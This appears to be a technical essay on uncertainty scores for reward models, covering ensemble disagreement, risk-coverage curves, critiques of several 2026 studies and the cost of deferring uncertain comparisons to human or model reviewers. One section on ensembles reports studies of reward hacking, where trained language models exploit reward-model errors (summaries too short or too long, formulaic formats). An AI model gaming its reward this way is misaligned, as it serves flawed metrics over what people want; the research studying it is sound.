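Every ensemble member gives the close call a margin of 0.2, which means a 55% preference. Because every member predicts that people are almost evenly split, rules based on disagreement accept the comparison. If the reference label is one person's choice, the model will be wrong on about 45% of comparisons like this one, and only the margin rule flags them.

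The interval rule withholds the second comparison unnecessarily, since the ensemble members differ only in their general reward levels. The rule would decide this comparison if it used centred rewards or the standard deviation of the margin. An ensemble is most useful in cases like the third comparison, where the average margin of 1.3 is well above the threshold but one member scores the other response higher.

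In the fourth comparison, all the members are confident and agree, but a distance score withholds it anyway. This may be right, because the members could share a mistake on this topic, or wrong, because the better response could be obvious to anybody. Distance alone can't separate these cases because it doesn't account for the margin.

The rules also differ in how finely they can be adjusted. Three members can only vote 3–0 or 2–1, so a split-verdict rule gives only one coverage level below 100%. The interval rule can produce a full curve if the developer varies $\beta$, which is the same as ranking comparisons by $|\bar m|/(u + u')$, where $u$ and $u'$ are the standard deviations of the two rewards. Dividing by the standard deviation of the margin instead of $u + u'$ is better founded, and it raises the ratio in the second comparison from 0.2 to 8.

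### Why ensemble members agree on the same error

An ensemble's spread only shows the errors that its members don't share. Let $m^*$ be the margin that a perfect reward model would give. Member $k$ gives

$$m_k = m^* + s + e_k$$

where $s$ is an error common to all the members and $e_k$ is specific to one. The common error cancels when the members' margins are compared, so the spread only measures $e_k$. Adding members averages out the individual errors but leaves $s$ in place. A very large ensemble could be unanimous and wrong.

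Gleave and Irving found that using an ensemble's disagreement to choose which comparisons people should label worked no better than choosing at random. To find out why, they trained a reward model on the full dataset and used its probabilities to generate labels for an ensemble trained on part of the data, so that they knew the correct probability for every comparison. The ensemble's disagreement had a rank correlation of at most 0.36 with its actual error. Giving the members different random samples of the data made no significant difference.

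They suspected that the ensemble members were too similar because they all came from one pretrained model. Fine-tuning works well with little data because it stays close to what the pretrained model has already learned, but this also keeps the members alike. They suggested pretraining several smaller models from scratch instead.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, were more optimistic about ensembles as a defence against reward hacking, though their experiments used a larger reward model in place of human judgment. Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences and directly tested separate pretraining. For each of three model sizes, they pretrained five language models that differed only in random seed, which sets the starting weights and the sample of training text. They then fine-tuned each one five times, giving 25 reward models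 per task and size.

These models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. On a summarization task, the 25 medium-sized models averaged 69.3% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.7 points. But when two models with different pretraining each picked the best of 16 responses, they disagreed more than half the time. Reward models that shared pretraining with the model that picked a response also rated that response more highly than other reward models did. Shared pretraining therefore makes ensemble members agree more than they should.

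Ensembles of reward models that were pretrained separately reduced reward hacking more than ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning, and both did better than single models. Even with ensembles, language models trained for factual summaries still made them too short, those trained for summary quality made them too long, and assistants overused formulaic answer formats. All the reward models had learned from the same human choices, so separate pretraining couldn't remove mistakes they had all learned from those choices.

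Separate pretraining takes a lot of compute, and much of the later work has looked for less demanding ensembles that share more of the network. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* reports that linear heads on a shared encoder performed about as well as a full ensemble, with far less memory and time. According to *UMM-RM* (2025), another study found LoRA ensembles more effective than linear heads against reward hacking. These results concern the language model that comes out of training, so they don't establish that a shared-encoder ensemble is good at identifying wrong verdicts.

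The spread among heads that read the same internal vector may be a poor measure of uncertainty. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026), a study of models that predict a robot's movements, points out that such heads have correlated errors by construction. If the vector leaves out the detail that decides a comparison, no head can recover it, and the heads' spread can't show that it is missing. In one test, the spread among five fully separate models matched their errors about twice as well. But those models also had 3.5 times as many parameters, and when the sizes were matched, the improvement was too small for the experiment to confirm.

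How often pairs of ensemble members fail together doesn't determine how often all of them do. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) cites a recent result to this effect. Suppose three members each get 20 of 100 comparisons wrong, and every pair has 8 of those errors in common. If the 8 are the same comparisons for every pair, the ensemble is unanimously wrong on them, and disagreement can't flag those errors. If they are different for each pair, every error produces a split vote. The pairwise correlations are the same in both cases, so an evaluator with reference labels should count the unanimous errors directly.

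A distance score can catch some errors that an ensemble misses, but only on inputs unlike the training data. If annotators have consistently rewarded long answers on a common topic, the mistake is in a well-covered part of the training data. The reward model can then prefer the wrong answer even when the margin is large, the ensemble members agree and the distance is small.

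## What published tests of reward-model uncertainty found

Three studies from 2026 offer partial evidence on whether any of these scores finds mistakes that the margin would miss. Wang and colleagues measured accuracy at four coverage levels. Pan and colleagues measured prediction error on the half of the responses with the lowest uncertainty. *RewardUQ* compared four methods by how often their confident verdicts were right. None of the three included the margin in its comparison, so a developer can't tell from them how much a more elaborate score would improve on it.

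### Accuracy at four coverage levels

Wang and colleagues ranked cases by how uncertain their diffusion reward model was and removed the most uncertain 10%, 20% and 30%. For comparisons, they used the score described earlier, which is highest when each response wins half of the sampled draws. For best-of-N, they took the two responses with the highest average rewards and estimated how often the second would score higher than the first if a new reward were drawn for each.

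The test used RMB and the five parts of PPE Correctness: mathematics (MATH), graduate-level science (GPQA), general knowledge (MMLU-Pro), following instructions (IFEval) and programming (MBPP+). The PPE figures are for choosing one response from a set, so each case is a prompt rather than a comparison.

| Accuracy (%) at a coverage of | 100% | 90% | 80% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMB helpfulness, comparisons | 80.80 | 83.58 | 86.02 | 88.11 |
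| RMB harmlessness, comparisons | 73.97 | 76.33 | 77.61 | 78.52 |
| RMB helpfulness, best-of-N | 65.67 | 67.91 | 69.77 | 72.15 |
| RMB harmlessness, best-of-N | 61.24 | 64.41 | 66.54 | 68.23 |
| PPE, MATH | 50.78 | 53.15 | 55.37 | 56.98 |
| PPE, GPQA | 44.73 | 45.34 | 46.83 | 48.32 |
| PPE, MMLU-Pro | 60.94 | 62.26 | 63.66 | 62.85 |
| PPE, IFEval | 62.89 | 62.69 | 62.93 | 64.25 |
| PPE, MBPP+ | 69.43 | 69.96 | 70.20 | 70.42 |

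On the helpfulness comparisons, selective risk fell from 19.2% to 11.9%. Four points are too few for a full curve, but they are enough to calculate how often the model was wrong in each tenth of the comparisons it abstained on. Selective risk multiplied by coverage gives generalized risk, and the drop in generalized risk between two coverage levels is the number of errors in that tenth as a share of all comparisons.

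| Error rate among RMB comparisons | Most uncertain tenth | Second tenth | Third tenth | Remaining 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 44% | 36% | 29% | 12% |
| Harmlessness | 47% | 34% | 29% | 21% |

On both sets, the model's error rate rises with the uncertainty score from each tenth of the comparisons to the next, and in the most uncertain tenth the model does little better than chance. The withheld comparisons have about the same error rate in the two sets, but the remaining comparisons do not. On harmlessness, the model is still wrong about a fifth of the time after the most uncertain 30% are withheld, so more than half of its errors are in the comparisons it still judges.

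Sampling error is unlikely to explain the gains on RMB. Even with only 1,000 independent comparisons, the 95% interval for the 7.3-point gain on helpfulness would be about ±1.8 points. A bigger worry is that the labels come from GPT-4, so 88% accuracy means agreement with GPT-4 and not necessarily with people. Some of the improvement may come from comparisons on which GPT-4's habits are easy to predict.

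The results on PPE Correctness are weaker. Accuracy rose by an average of 2.81 points as coverage fell from 100% to 70%, but on MMLU-Pro it dropped between 80% and 70%. The published percentages are consistent with a set of 512 MMLU-Pro prompts, with 261 of 410 correct at 80% coverage and 225 of 358 correct at 70%. On those counts, the step from 80% to 70% removed 52 prompts, and the model had been right on 36 of them (69%), compared with 63% of the prompts it kept. With so few prompts removed, the 69% has a margin of error of about 13 points, so the drop could easily be chance.

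The same arithmetic applies to the gains. If the prompts are independent, the approximate 95% intervals for the gain from 100% to 70% coverage are:

| PPE task | Gain (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 6.20 | 3.4 to 9.0 |
| GPQA | 3.59 | 0.8 to 6.4 |
| MMLU-Pro | 1.91 | −0.9 to 4.7 |
| IFEval | 1.36 | −1.4 to 4.1 |
| MBPP+ | 0.99 | −1.7 to 3.6 |
| Average | 2.81 | 1.6 to 4.0 |

Only MATH and GPQA show a clear benefit on their own. On IFEval, the most uncertain tenth was slightly more accurate than the rest.

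One likely reason is that the best-of-N score compares only the top two responses. In PPE Correctness, several responses to a prompt can be correct. If the top two are both correct programs, the model's uncertainty about which is better may be high, but either choice is right and withholding the prompt only loses a correct answer. If both are wrong, the top response is wrong however large the gap between them. For mathematics and multiple-choice questions, a better score might compare the top response with the highest-ranked response that has a different final answer.

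### Could the margin have done the same?

The diffusion model also has a margin, which is the difference between the two responses' average sampled rewards. Suppose the samples are normally distributed and the difference between two draws has a standard deviation of 0.5 in every comparison. The leading response then wins 69% of draws when the margin is 0.25 and 84% when it is 0.5. With the spread fixed, a larger margin always gives a lower uncertainty score, so ranking by the sampled score and ranking by the margin produce the same risk–coverage curve. The samples can improve on the margin only if the spread varies between comparisons and that variation helps locate errors.

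Wang and colleagues did not plot the curve for the margin in the main text or supplementary experiments. They describe the gains as evidence that the reward distributions are informative beyond their means, but the means alone could have produced every gain in the first table.

Another of their experiments isolates the effect of the spread. They chose among responses by the average reward minus 0.4 standard deviations, which penalises responses whose sampled rewards vary a lot. This beat the plain average in all nine settings, by between 0.06 and 0.38 percentage points. With 32 responses per PPE prompt, accuracy rose from 57.64% to 57.80%, or roughly four more correct choices out of 2,555. The five PPE settings use the same prompts with different numbers of responses, so their results are not independent. The spread may carry a little extra information about which response to choose, but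 this experiment doesn't show whether it helps decide which comparisons to withhold.

The samples also take time to produce. Scoring one response took 63.6 milliseconds, 63% longer than the 39.0 milliseconds for FsfairX, the ordinary reward model whose encoder Wang and colleagues reused. Most of the extra time went on the denoising steps. Drawing 32 samples instead of one added only about a millisecond, because the computer draws them in parallel.

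Wang and colleagues also trained two versions of the model, one on ratings of separate qualities and one on preference pairs, but they do not say which version produced these results. Readers who have only preference pairs to train on therefore cannot tell whether the results would apply to their models.

### Error on the least uncertain half

Pan and colleagues tested more competing methods, but their reward models predict the rating of a single response instead of choosing between two. They used helpfulness ratings from HelpSteer, overall scores from UltraFeedback and severity levels from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset about harmful responses. The researchers ranked the test responses by each method's uncertainty and measured prediction error on the least uncertain half. As a baseline, they measured error on a random half, repeating the draw five times.

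They used three measures. The mean squared error (MSE) averages the squared differences between predicted and actual ratings, and the mean absolute error (MAE) averages their sizes. The third, $R^2$, compares the squared error with the variance of the actual ratings among the retained responses:

$$R^2@50 = 1 - \frac{\text{MSE}@50}{V_{50}}$$

where "@50" means that only the retained half counts and $V_{50}$ is that variance. An $R^2$ of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means doing no better than giving every retained response their average rating.

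Pan and colleagues' quantile method, uncertainty-aware reward modeling (UARM), ranked first on all three measures in all three datasets, against twelve other methods and the random baseline. The three measures rank the other methods differently. The table gives some of the HelpSteer results. Its last column is calculated from the published figures as $V_{50} = \text{MSE}/(1-R^2)$.

| Method on HelpSteer | $R^2$@50 | MSE@50 | MAE@50 | Variance of retained ratings |
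|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random half | 0.357 | 0.611 | 0.595 | 0.95 |
| MC-Dropout | 0.369 | 0.437 | 0.506 | 0.69 |
| CQR (quantiles with conformal calibration) | 0.409 | 0.432 | 0.458 | 0.73 |
| TorchNaut (learned uncertainty with no assumed distribution) | 0.527 | 0.499 | 0.519 | 1.05 |
| Clear (aleatoric and epistemic combined) | 0.521 | 0.396 | 0.478 | 0.83 |
| UARM | 0.543 | 0.387 | 0.423 | 0.85 |

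MC-Dropout does better than TorchNaut on mean squared error (MSE), 0.437 against 0.499, but much worse on $R^2$, 0.369 against 0.527. Among the 14 rows in the full results, MC-Dropout ranks sixth by MSE and thirteenth by $R^2$, while TorchNaut ranks tenth and tied for second.

The actual ratings in the half of the responses that MC-Dropout kept had a variance of 0.69, compared with 1.05 in the half that TorchNaut kept. Ratings that vary less are easier to predict, because a guess near their average has a small error, but the same squared error also gives a lower $R^2$. The effect is larger on UltraFeedback, where the retained ratings had a variance of about 3.4 in the random half and 1.1 in the half chosen by CQR. Much of the difference in squared error there, 0.406 for CQR against 1.481 for the random half, therefore comes from CQR choosing responses with similar ratings.

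MSE and $R^2$ on single ratings can't substitute for selective risk on comparisons. Suppose the retained responses all have true ratings between 2.8 and 3.2 and the model predicts 3.0 for each. The squared error is at most 0.04, but the predictions don't show which of any two responses is better. A model that rates both responses to a prompt exactly one point too high has a squared error of 1 but still chooses the better one.

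### Did each method bring its own predictions?

A lower error in the retained half could mean that a method ranks responses better or that its predicted ratings were already more accurate. Pan and colleagues started every method from the FsfairX encoder and used output networks of the same size, but they do not state outright whether the methods shared one set of predictions. UARM predicts the median of its quantiles, while an ensemble normally predicts the average of its members. If each method used its own predictions, the results do not separate better ranking from more accurate ratings.

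The row for split conformal prediction (SCP) suggests that they may have. In its basic form, SCP puts an interval of the same width around every prediction from an existing predictor. Every response then has the same uncertainty, so the choice of the "least uncertain half" is arbitrary. Yet SCP's half had a lower squared error than the random half on all three datasets, including 0.544 against 0.611 on HelpSteer. The researchers may have used a variant whose interval widths differ between responses. Otherwise, the improvement must come from different predictions, the order of tied responses in the file, or chance.

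On PKU-SafeRLHF, CQR's absolute error was 0.305 in the half of responses it trusted most, compared with 0.206 in the random half, although its squared error was lower. This may be because CQR's predictor makes many moderate errors where the baseline makes a few large ones. Reporting each method's error on all the responses would have settled this, because two methods with the same predictions have the same error at full coverage.

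UARM's lead varies by dataset. On PKU-SafeRLHF, its squared error was 0.013 and the runner-up's was 0.042. On HelpSteer, the gap was smaller, at 0.387 for UARM and 0.396 for Clear, and the results give one value per method with no interval. Pan and colleagues also list VBLL, PRCP and CPCP as baselines, but the main results omit them. The researchers designed UARM to make reinforcement learning more stable by giving less weight to uncertain rewards, but their main experiments test only how well it predicts ratings, and they leave broader tests of training to future work.

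### Confident verdicts in RewardUQ

*RewardUQ* comes closest to the setting of a risk–coverage curve, because it tests verdicts on comparisons. It calls a verdict confident when the intervals around the two rewards don't overlap, and divides the comparisons into four groups:

| | Confident | Unconfident |
|---|---|---|
| Right | CT (confident true) | UT |
| Wrong | CF (confident false) | UF |

Each rate is a share of all comparisons. If the model decides only when it is confident, then

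$$\text{coverage} = CT + CF, \qquad \text{selective risk} = \frac{CF}{CT+CF}$$

and $CF$ on its own is the generalized risk. The confident-true and confident-false rates therefore fix one point on a risk–coverage curve. For the reward model that decides 600 of 1,000 comparisons and gets 60 of them wrong, CT is 54% and CF is 6%.

To rank methods, *RewardUQ* combines these rates with the accuracy at full coverage, $w$, into a ranking score:

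$$RS_\alpha = \frac{CT}{w + \alpha(1-w)} - \frac{CF}{(1-w) + \alpha w}$$

With $\alpha = 0$, the ranking score is the share of right verdicts that are confident minus the share of wrong verdicts that are confident, so overall accuracy does not affect it. With $\alpha = 1$, the score is $CT - CF$. *RewardUQ* uses $\alpha = 0.2$ as a compromise between the two. At that setting and 80% accuracy, the example scores $0.54/0.84 - 0.06/0.36 = 0.476$.

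The result depends on where the intervals put the threshold. Suppose narrower intervals let the same model decide 800 comparisons, with 112 errors. The ranking score rises to 0.508. If the model decides everything, the score falls to 0.397. The order of the comparisons and the curve stay the same in all these cases. *RewardUQ* set the half-width of the intervals to 2 standard deviations for the ensemble of heads and for Monte Carlo dropout, and to 0.5 for the Bayesian linear head. A method could score worse than another because its uncertainty orders comparisons badly or because its multiplier picks an unfavourable point on a good curve.

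The ranking score can also be higher for the less accurate of two models that make the same confident decisions. Take a second model that also has a CT of 54% and a CF of 6% but is right on only 70% of all comparisons. Its coverage is still 60% and its selective risk 10%, but its ranking score is $0.54/0.76 - 0.06/0.44 = 0.574$, well above the first model's 0.476. The score is higher because more of the withheld verdicts are wrong. The second model is no better for a team that withholds those comparisons, and it is worse for a team that sometimes has to fall back on the model's own verdict.

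The penalty for a confident error in *RewardUQ*'s ranking score changes with accuracy. One confident error cancels about 2.3 confident correct verdicts at 80% accuracy, but only 1.3 at 60%. Someone who knows how harmful an error is would want to set that penalty directly. *RewardUQ* discusses the score's trade-offs at length and acknowledges that they may not fit every use.

### No winner, and a large effect of the starting model

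*RewardUQ* compared ensembles of heads, ensembles of LoRA adapters, Monte Carlo dropout with DPO, and a Bayesian linear head. The researchers tuned each method on UltraFeedback, choosing the settings with the highest ranking score among those that were reasonably calibrated. They trained models with each method on three preference datasets of about 62,000, 77,000 and 273,000 comparisons and tested them on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2. They started from general-purpose Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and Skywork reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion, which other developers had already trained on around 26 million preference pairs.

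The Bayesian linear head did best in most settings but fell behind the ensemble of heads when the training data came from UltraFeedback. The starting model and its size made the most difference. Methods that keep the language model fixed, such as the Bayesian head and the ensemble of heads, improved a great deal when they started from a Skywork reward model. When they started from plain Qwen3, they did worse than the LoRA ensemble and Monte Carlo dropout, which also adjust the language model. This makes sense because a head on a fixed model can use only the information already in the embedding.

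Larger models brought diminishing returns. The confident-true rate rose with size, but the confident-false rate fell more slowly, which *RewardUQ* attributes to overconfidence. The researchers ran the LoRA ensemble and dropout only up to 4 billion parameters because of the computation required, so the results for the largest models don't cover those methods.

These results are more useful for deciding which reward model to train than for finding the best uncertainty score for an existing one, because changing the starting model changes the verdicts as well as the uncertainty. The Skywork models had higher accuracy, and accuracy is part of the ranking score. *RewardUQ* helps by plotting accuracy and the two confident rates separately, but it shows each method at only one coverage, which differs between methods. If one method has a CT of 60% and a CF of 8% and another has 50% and 5%, the first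 has higher coverage and the second has lower selective risk, so these four rates aren't enough to determine which has the better curve.

Using RewardBench as the test set adds some doubt about the starting models. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reports an average that excludes RewardBench because of known contamination, meaning that test material is in training data. If any of the 26 million pairs overlap with RewardBench, the Skywork models could look more accurate, and their confidence more justified, than they would on new comparisons. Repeating the test on a newer benchmark would show whether the advantage holds.

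The reward model in that paper gives each response a probability for every rating from 1 to 9, and the paper proposes the variance of those probabilities as a measure of confidence. Its main experiments report accuracy and calibration at full coverage, without using the variance to withhold cases. With extra training on quality labels, accuracy on RewardBench rose from 81.04% to 90.90%, and expected calibration error fell from 10.62% to 5.18%. As the earlier examples showed, a model can be well calibrated even when its confidence scores don't help separate correct judgments from errors. These figures therefore don't establish that withholding the high-variance cases would remove many errors.

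### What a fair comparison needs

A fair test of uncertainty scores uses one reward model to choose the better response in every comparison, then ranks those same choices by each score. Any difference between the risk–coverage curves then comes from the ranking.

Wang and colleagues and Pan and colleagues have already done much of the groundwork by building their models on the same encoder, FsfairX. Wang and colleagues needed 9.4 seconds and 4.4 megabytes to compute and store embeddings for 256 responses. At that rate, 10,000 comparisons with two responses each would take about 12 minutes and 340 megabytes. An evaluator could train an ensemble of heads, a Bayesian head and a diffusion head on the same data, then apply all their scores to the choices made by FsfairX's original reward output.

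A symmetric uncertainty score can mislead when it comes from a model that disagrees with the fixed verdict. Suppose FsfairX prefers $y$, but the diffusion head gives $y'$ the higher reward in 95% of draws. The symmetric diffusion score is then only 0.1, which would mark the comparison as safe even though the two models disagree. The evaluator should instead rank comparisons by the probability that the head assigns to FsfairX's choice, which is 5% here. Repeating the test with the diffusion head's own verdicts fixed would also be useful, because a score may be better at finding the mistakes of the model it came from.

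Every plot should include the absolute margin of the fixed model as a control. A second control is useful for scores that combine a margin with a spread, such as the overlap of two intervals. In the *RewardUQ* rule, replacing the standard deviations with the same constant for every comparison leaves only a margin threshold. If the curve barely changes, the standard deviations from the ensemble or Bayesian calculation added almost nothing to the margin.

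Each score should then produce a full risk–coverage curve. For interval methods, this requires varying the multiplier instead of fixing it at 2 or 0.5. The difference between any two curves should have a confidence interval from the paired bootstrap described earlier.

Detecting small differences in selective risk between two scores takes a large test set. Suppose each score accepts 70% of the comparisons, six sevenths of those are accepted by both, and the model errs on about 30% of the comparisons that only one score accepts. Measuring the difference in selective risk to within 1 percentage point, with 95% confidence, then takes about 3,300 independent comparisons. With 512 comparisons, the size of most PPE tasks, the margin of error is ±2.5 points.

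## Choosing a score for a given review budget and cost

A team can choose its uncertainty score from the risk–coverage curve alone if it drops uncertain comparisons, but if it pays people to judge them, it also has to account for the price of a review and the reviewers' mistakes.

### When a review is worth its cost

Take a single comparison. Let $p$ be the probability that the reward model is wrong about it and $q$ the probability that a reviewer would be wrong. A review costs $b$ and a wrong verdict costs $L$. Leaving the decision to the model costs $pL$ on average, and sending it to the reviewer costs $b + qL$. The review is worth paying for when

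$$p > \frac{b}{L} + q$$

If a review costs a fifth as much as an error and the reviewer errs 20% of the time, the threshold is $0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4$. A comparison with $p = 0.45$ should go to the reviewer, because review lowers the expected cost from 0.45 errors to 0.40. At $p = 0.3$, review would raise it from 0.30 to 0.40.

A calibrated reward model never has $p$ above 0.5, because it picks the response it considers more likely to be preferred. With a threshold of 0.4, only comparisons with an absolute margin below about 0.41 qualify for review. No comparisons qualify if the cost ratio $b/L$ and the reviewer's error probability add up to 0.5 or more. Real reward models are often overconfident, so a team should estimate $p$ from test comparisons with similar uncertainty scores instead of calculating it from the margin.

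Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, prove the rule for free reviews, which is to defer whenever the expert is at least as likely to be right as the classifier's best guess. They also allow the review cost to vary from case to case. *Realizable $H$-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) defines the cost of deferring as $\alpha$ times the expert's error plus a fixed $\beta$, which covers cases where a reviewer's mistake does more or less damage than the model's. The review is then worthwhile when $pL > \alpha q + \beta$.

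Chow's rule is the special case in which deferring costs the same for every comparison, so a single threshold on the model's confidence is enough. When $q$ varies, the right decision can differ between two comparisons with the same margin.

### Spending a fixed budget

Many teams have a set number of reviews and no agreed price for an error. The expected number of errors is

$$\sum_{\text{decided}} p_i + \sum_{\text{reviewed}} q_i \;=\; \sum_{\text{all}} p_i \;-\; \sum_{\text{reviewed}} (p_i - q_i)$$

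The sum over all comparisons doesn't depend on which ones the team reviews, so the best use of the budget is to review those with the largest expected gain, $p - q$. Sorting by $p$ alone gives the same order if reviewers are equally reliable on every comparison, but it can waste reviews if they tend to make errors on the same comparisons as the model.

Suppose a team has 1,000 comparisons and can review 200:

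| Type of comparison | Number | Model error | Reviewer error | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People are split | 200 | 45% | 40% | 5 points |
| Unfamiliar to the model, easy for a person | 200 | 30% | 5% | 25 points |
| Routine | 600 | 5% | 5% | 0 |

Without review, the model makes 180 errors. If the score ranks the split comparisons as most uncertain, reviewers get those and 170 errors remain, a system error of 17%. If it ranks the unfamiliar ones as most uncertain, 130 errors remain, or 13%.

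If the team drops the 200 comparisons instead, the score that selects split comparisons works better than the one that selects unfamiliar ones. Dropping the split comparisons leaves 90 errors among 800, a selective risk of 11.3%, while dropping the unfamiliar ones leaves 120, or 15%. So the best score for cleaning training data can be the wrong one for choosing what people review.

The gain from the last comparison in the budget also helps a team decide whether the budget is the right size. If the gain is 5 percentage points, 20 more reviews like it would prevent about one error, so they are worth buying only if an error costs more than 20 reviews. If the gain is negative, the team should leave part of the budget unspent.

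### The ten comparisons with a reviewer

System error is generalized risk plus the reviewers' errors as a share of all comparisons. Suppose the reviewer errs on 10% of whatever they receive. For the ten comparisons used earlier to draw the curves, scores A and B then give these expected system errors:

| Share reviewed | Score A | Score B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 10% | 0.31 | 0.21 |
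| 20% | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| 30% | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| 40% | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 50% | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 100% | 0.10 | 0.10 |

At a 20% budget, score B is much better. Score A is worse than no review there, because it sends the reviewer only correct verdicts, and the reviewer sometimes overturns them. At 50%, A sends all three errors to the reviewer, while B still leaves out the error it rates most confident. Reviewing half the comparisons using A even gives a lower error rate than reviewing all of them, 0.05 against 0.10.

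If the review budget isn't fixed, the team can add the cost of reviews, measured in errors, to the remaining errors. At a cost ratio of 0.2, A does best with 50% review, for a total of $0.05 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.15$, and B does best with 20% review, for a total of $0.12 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.16$. B has the lower total once the cost ratio exceeds about 0.23. When the ratio reaches 0.9, the team should stop using reviews.

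In this example, the reviewer's error rate adds the same amount to both scores at any given budget, so it doesn't affect which score is better. Real reviewers' error rates can affect this, because reviewers see different comparisons under each score.

### How accurate reviewers have to be

In Wang and colleagues' results on RMB, the most uncertain 30% of helpfulness comparisons contained about 57% of the reward model's errors, and the model was wrong on about 36% of that group. Reviewers would therefore have to be right on more than about 64% of those comparisons to lower the system error. If a review costs a fifth as much as an error, they would have to be right on about 84% for the reviews to be worth their cost.

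The value of a review falls quickly as the comparisons become less uncertain, which these averages don't show. The break-even accuracy is 56% for the most uncertain tenth of the comparisons, 64% for the second tenth and 71% for the third. The table gives the system error if reviewers err equally often in each tenth.

| Share reviewed | Reviewers wrong on 20% | Wrong on 30% | Wrong on 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
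| None | 19.2% | 19.2% | 19.2% |
| 10% | 16.8% | 17.8% | 18.8% |
| 20% | 15.2% | 17.2% | 19.2% |
| 30% | 14.3% | 17.3% | 20.3% |

If reviewers err on 30% of cases, sending them the third tenth makes the result slightly worse. If they err on 40%, only the first tenth is worth sending, and sending it reduces the error rate by less than half a percentage point.

RMB's labels come from GPT-4, so reviewers count as right here when they agree with it. They did so 75.4% of the time in RMB's own check, which is above the 64% needed to break even, but that sample included easy comparisons as well as hard ones. If people agree with GPT-4 on 80.4% of the comparisons the reward model decides, they must agree on 63.7% of the rest to average 75.4%, almost exactly the break-even rate. This is quite plausible, because the reward model reaches 88% on the comparisons it decides. Sending the uncertain 30% to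 people might not improve the measured result at all.

Agreement rates between people are often cited as a guide to how good reviewers are, but they don't measure accuracy directly. Feng and colleagues quote 66% for AlpacaFarm and 63% for MT-Bench, two collections of judgments on chatbot responses. The break-even accuracy lies between these figures, but it should be compared with the raters' accuracy, not their agreement. If two raters make independent mistakes, these rates mean that each is right about 75% to 78% of the time. Shared mistakes would raise agreement without raising accuracy.

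On questions of taste, deferring to a human can raise the measured error even when nobody has misjudged anything. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) describes the usual assumption that one annotator's label is a random draw from the preferences of the whole population. Suppose 70% of people prefer $y$, and the reference label is one person's choice. A reward model that always picks $y$ matches that label 70% of the time. A reviewer is another random person and matches it only $0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 58\%$ of the time, so deferring raises the measured error from 30% to 42%.

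Assigning several reviewers to each comparison helps if the team wants the majority preference. In the same example, one reviewer misses that preference 30% of the time, and a majority of three misses it 21.6% of the time. The two extra reviews prevent 8.4 errors per 100 comparisons, or 4.2 per 100 extra reviews. The team would do better to use them on new comparisons wherever the expected gain from a single review exceeds 4.2 percentage points.

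Better tools may be a cheaper way to lower $q$. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which curated preference data with people and language models together, reports that people working alone reached 81% agreement on objective comparisons and 76% on subjective ones. Language models alone reached 75% and 63%. People guiding language models, with relevant earlier examples retrieved for each case, reached 93% and 84%. These are still agreement rates, but the gap suggests that a team should measure $q$ with the tools its reviewers will use.

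### What a review costs

Published prices for human preference judgments are scarce. Feng and colleagues use a figure from earlier work, $0.0022 per token. Their harder comparisons average 1,911 tokens, so one judgment costs about $4.20 and the 19,500 judgments in a full run of their test would cost $81,981. They estimate that the run would take 100 days, which assumes one person working nonstop. At eight hours a day, it would take about 300 working days.

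The price per token probably understates the cost of difficult comparisons. A judgment takes just over 7 minutes at the assumed reading speed of 260 tokens a minute, but the researchers who were timed needed 10.4 minutes for difficult comparisons. At the same hourly rate, that would raise the price per judgment to about $5.95.

Preventing one error costs $b/(p-q)$. If RMB comparisons also cost $4.20 each to review and reviewers err on 20% of them, each prevented error costs about $17 in the most uncertain tenth of comparisons, $26 in the next tenth and $49 in the third. A team that struggles to put a price on a wrong label may find it easier to decide which of these amounts it would pay to prevent one.

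Language models are far cheaper than human reviewers. Feng and colleagues estimate that an inexpensive commercial model could make all 19,500 judgments for under $7. At that price, $q$ matters much more than $b$, although a large model that reasons at length before answering costs more and takes longer.

Ding and colleagues treat the coverage axis of a risk–coverage curve as a cost axis, because every withheld prediction triggers expensive processing. This works if all reviews cost the same. If uncertain comparisons take longer to judge, two scores with equal coverage can differ in cost, and the one that defers harder comparisons will use up a fixed budget of reviewer hours sooner.

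### Sending uncertain comparisons to a stronger model

Xu and colleagues tested deferral with their SNGP preference model, trained on 6,766 preference pairs. They let DeepSeek-R1, a language model that reasons before giving a verdict, decide the comparisons the preference model was most uncertain about. As a control, they sent DeepSeek-R1 the same number of comparisons chosen at random. The reviewer was always a language model, so the results don't directly measure deferral to humans.

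The last column of the table gives estimates of the expected gain, $p - q$, among the comparisons added at each step. Each estimate is the rise in accuracy divided by the extra share of comparisons sent. The estimates are rough because both benchmarks weight their four categories equally, regardless of size.

| Share sent to DeepSeek-R1 | Accuracy, most uncertain sent | Accuracy, random ones sent | Gain on the added comparisons |
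|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, none | 87.3% | 87.3% | |
| 1.9% | 88.0% | 87.2% | 36 points |
| 9.2% | 89.2% | 87.5% | 17 points |
| 24.1% | 90.6% | 88.2% | 9 points |
| 42.5% | 91.6% | 89.1% | 5 points |
| All | 92.3% | 92.3% | 1 point |
| RM-Bench, none | 68.0% | 68.0% | |
| 2.0% | 68.7% | 68.5% | 35 points |
| 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% | 33 points |
| 26.7% | 76.6% | 73.5% | 31 points |
| 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% | 30 points |
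| All | 88.1% | 88.1% | 11 points |

On RewardBench, the gain falls steeply as the share sent to the judge grows, so the comparisons with the highest uncertainty scores are the ones where the judge helps most. On RM-Bench, where the reward model is weaker, the gain stays near 30 points up to a share of 44.1%, and only at higher shares does the score separate comparisons where the judge helps more from those where it helps less.

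If a call to the judge cost a tenth as much as an error, it would be worth sending roughly the most uncertain tenth of RewardBench and almost all of RM-Bench, even though the reward model, judge and score are the same. So a budget that suits one mix of prompts can be far too small for another.

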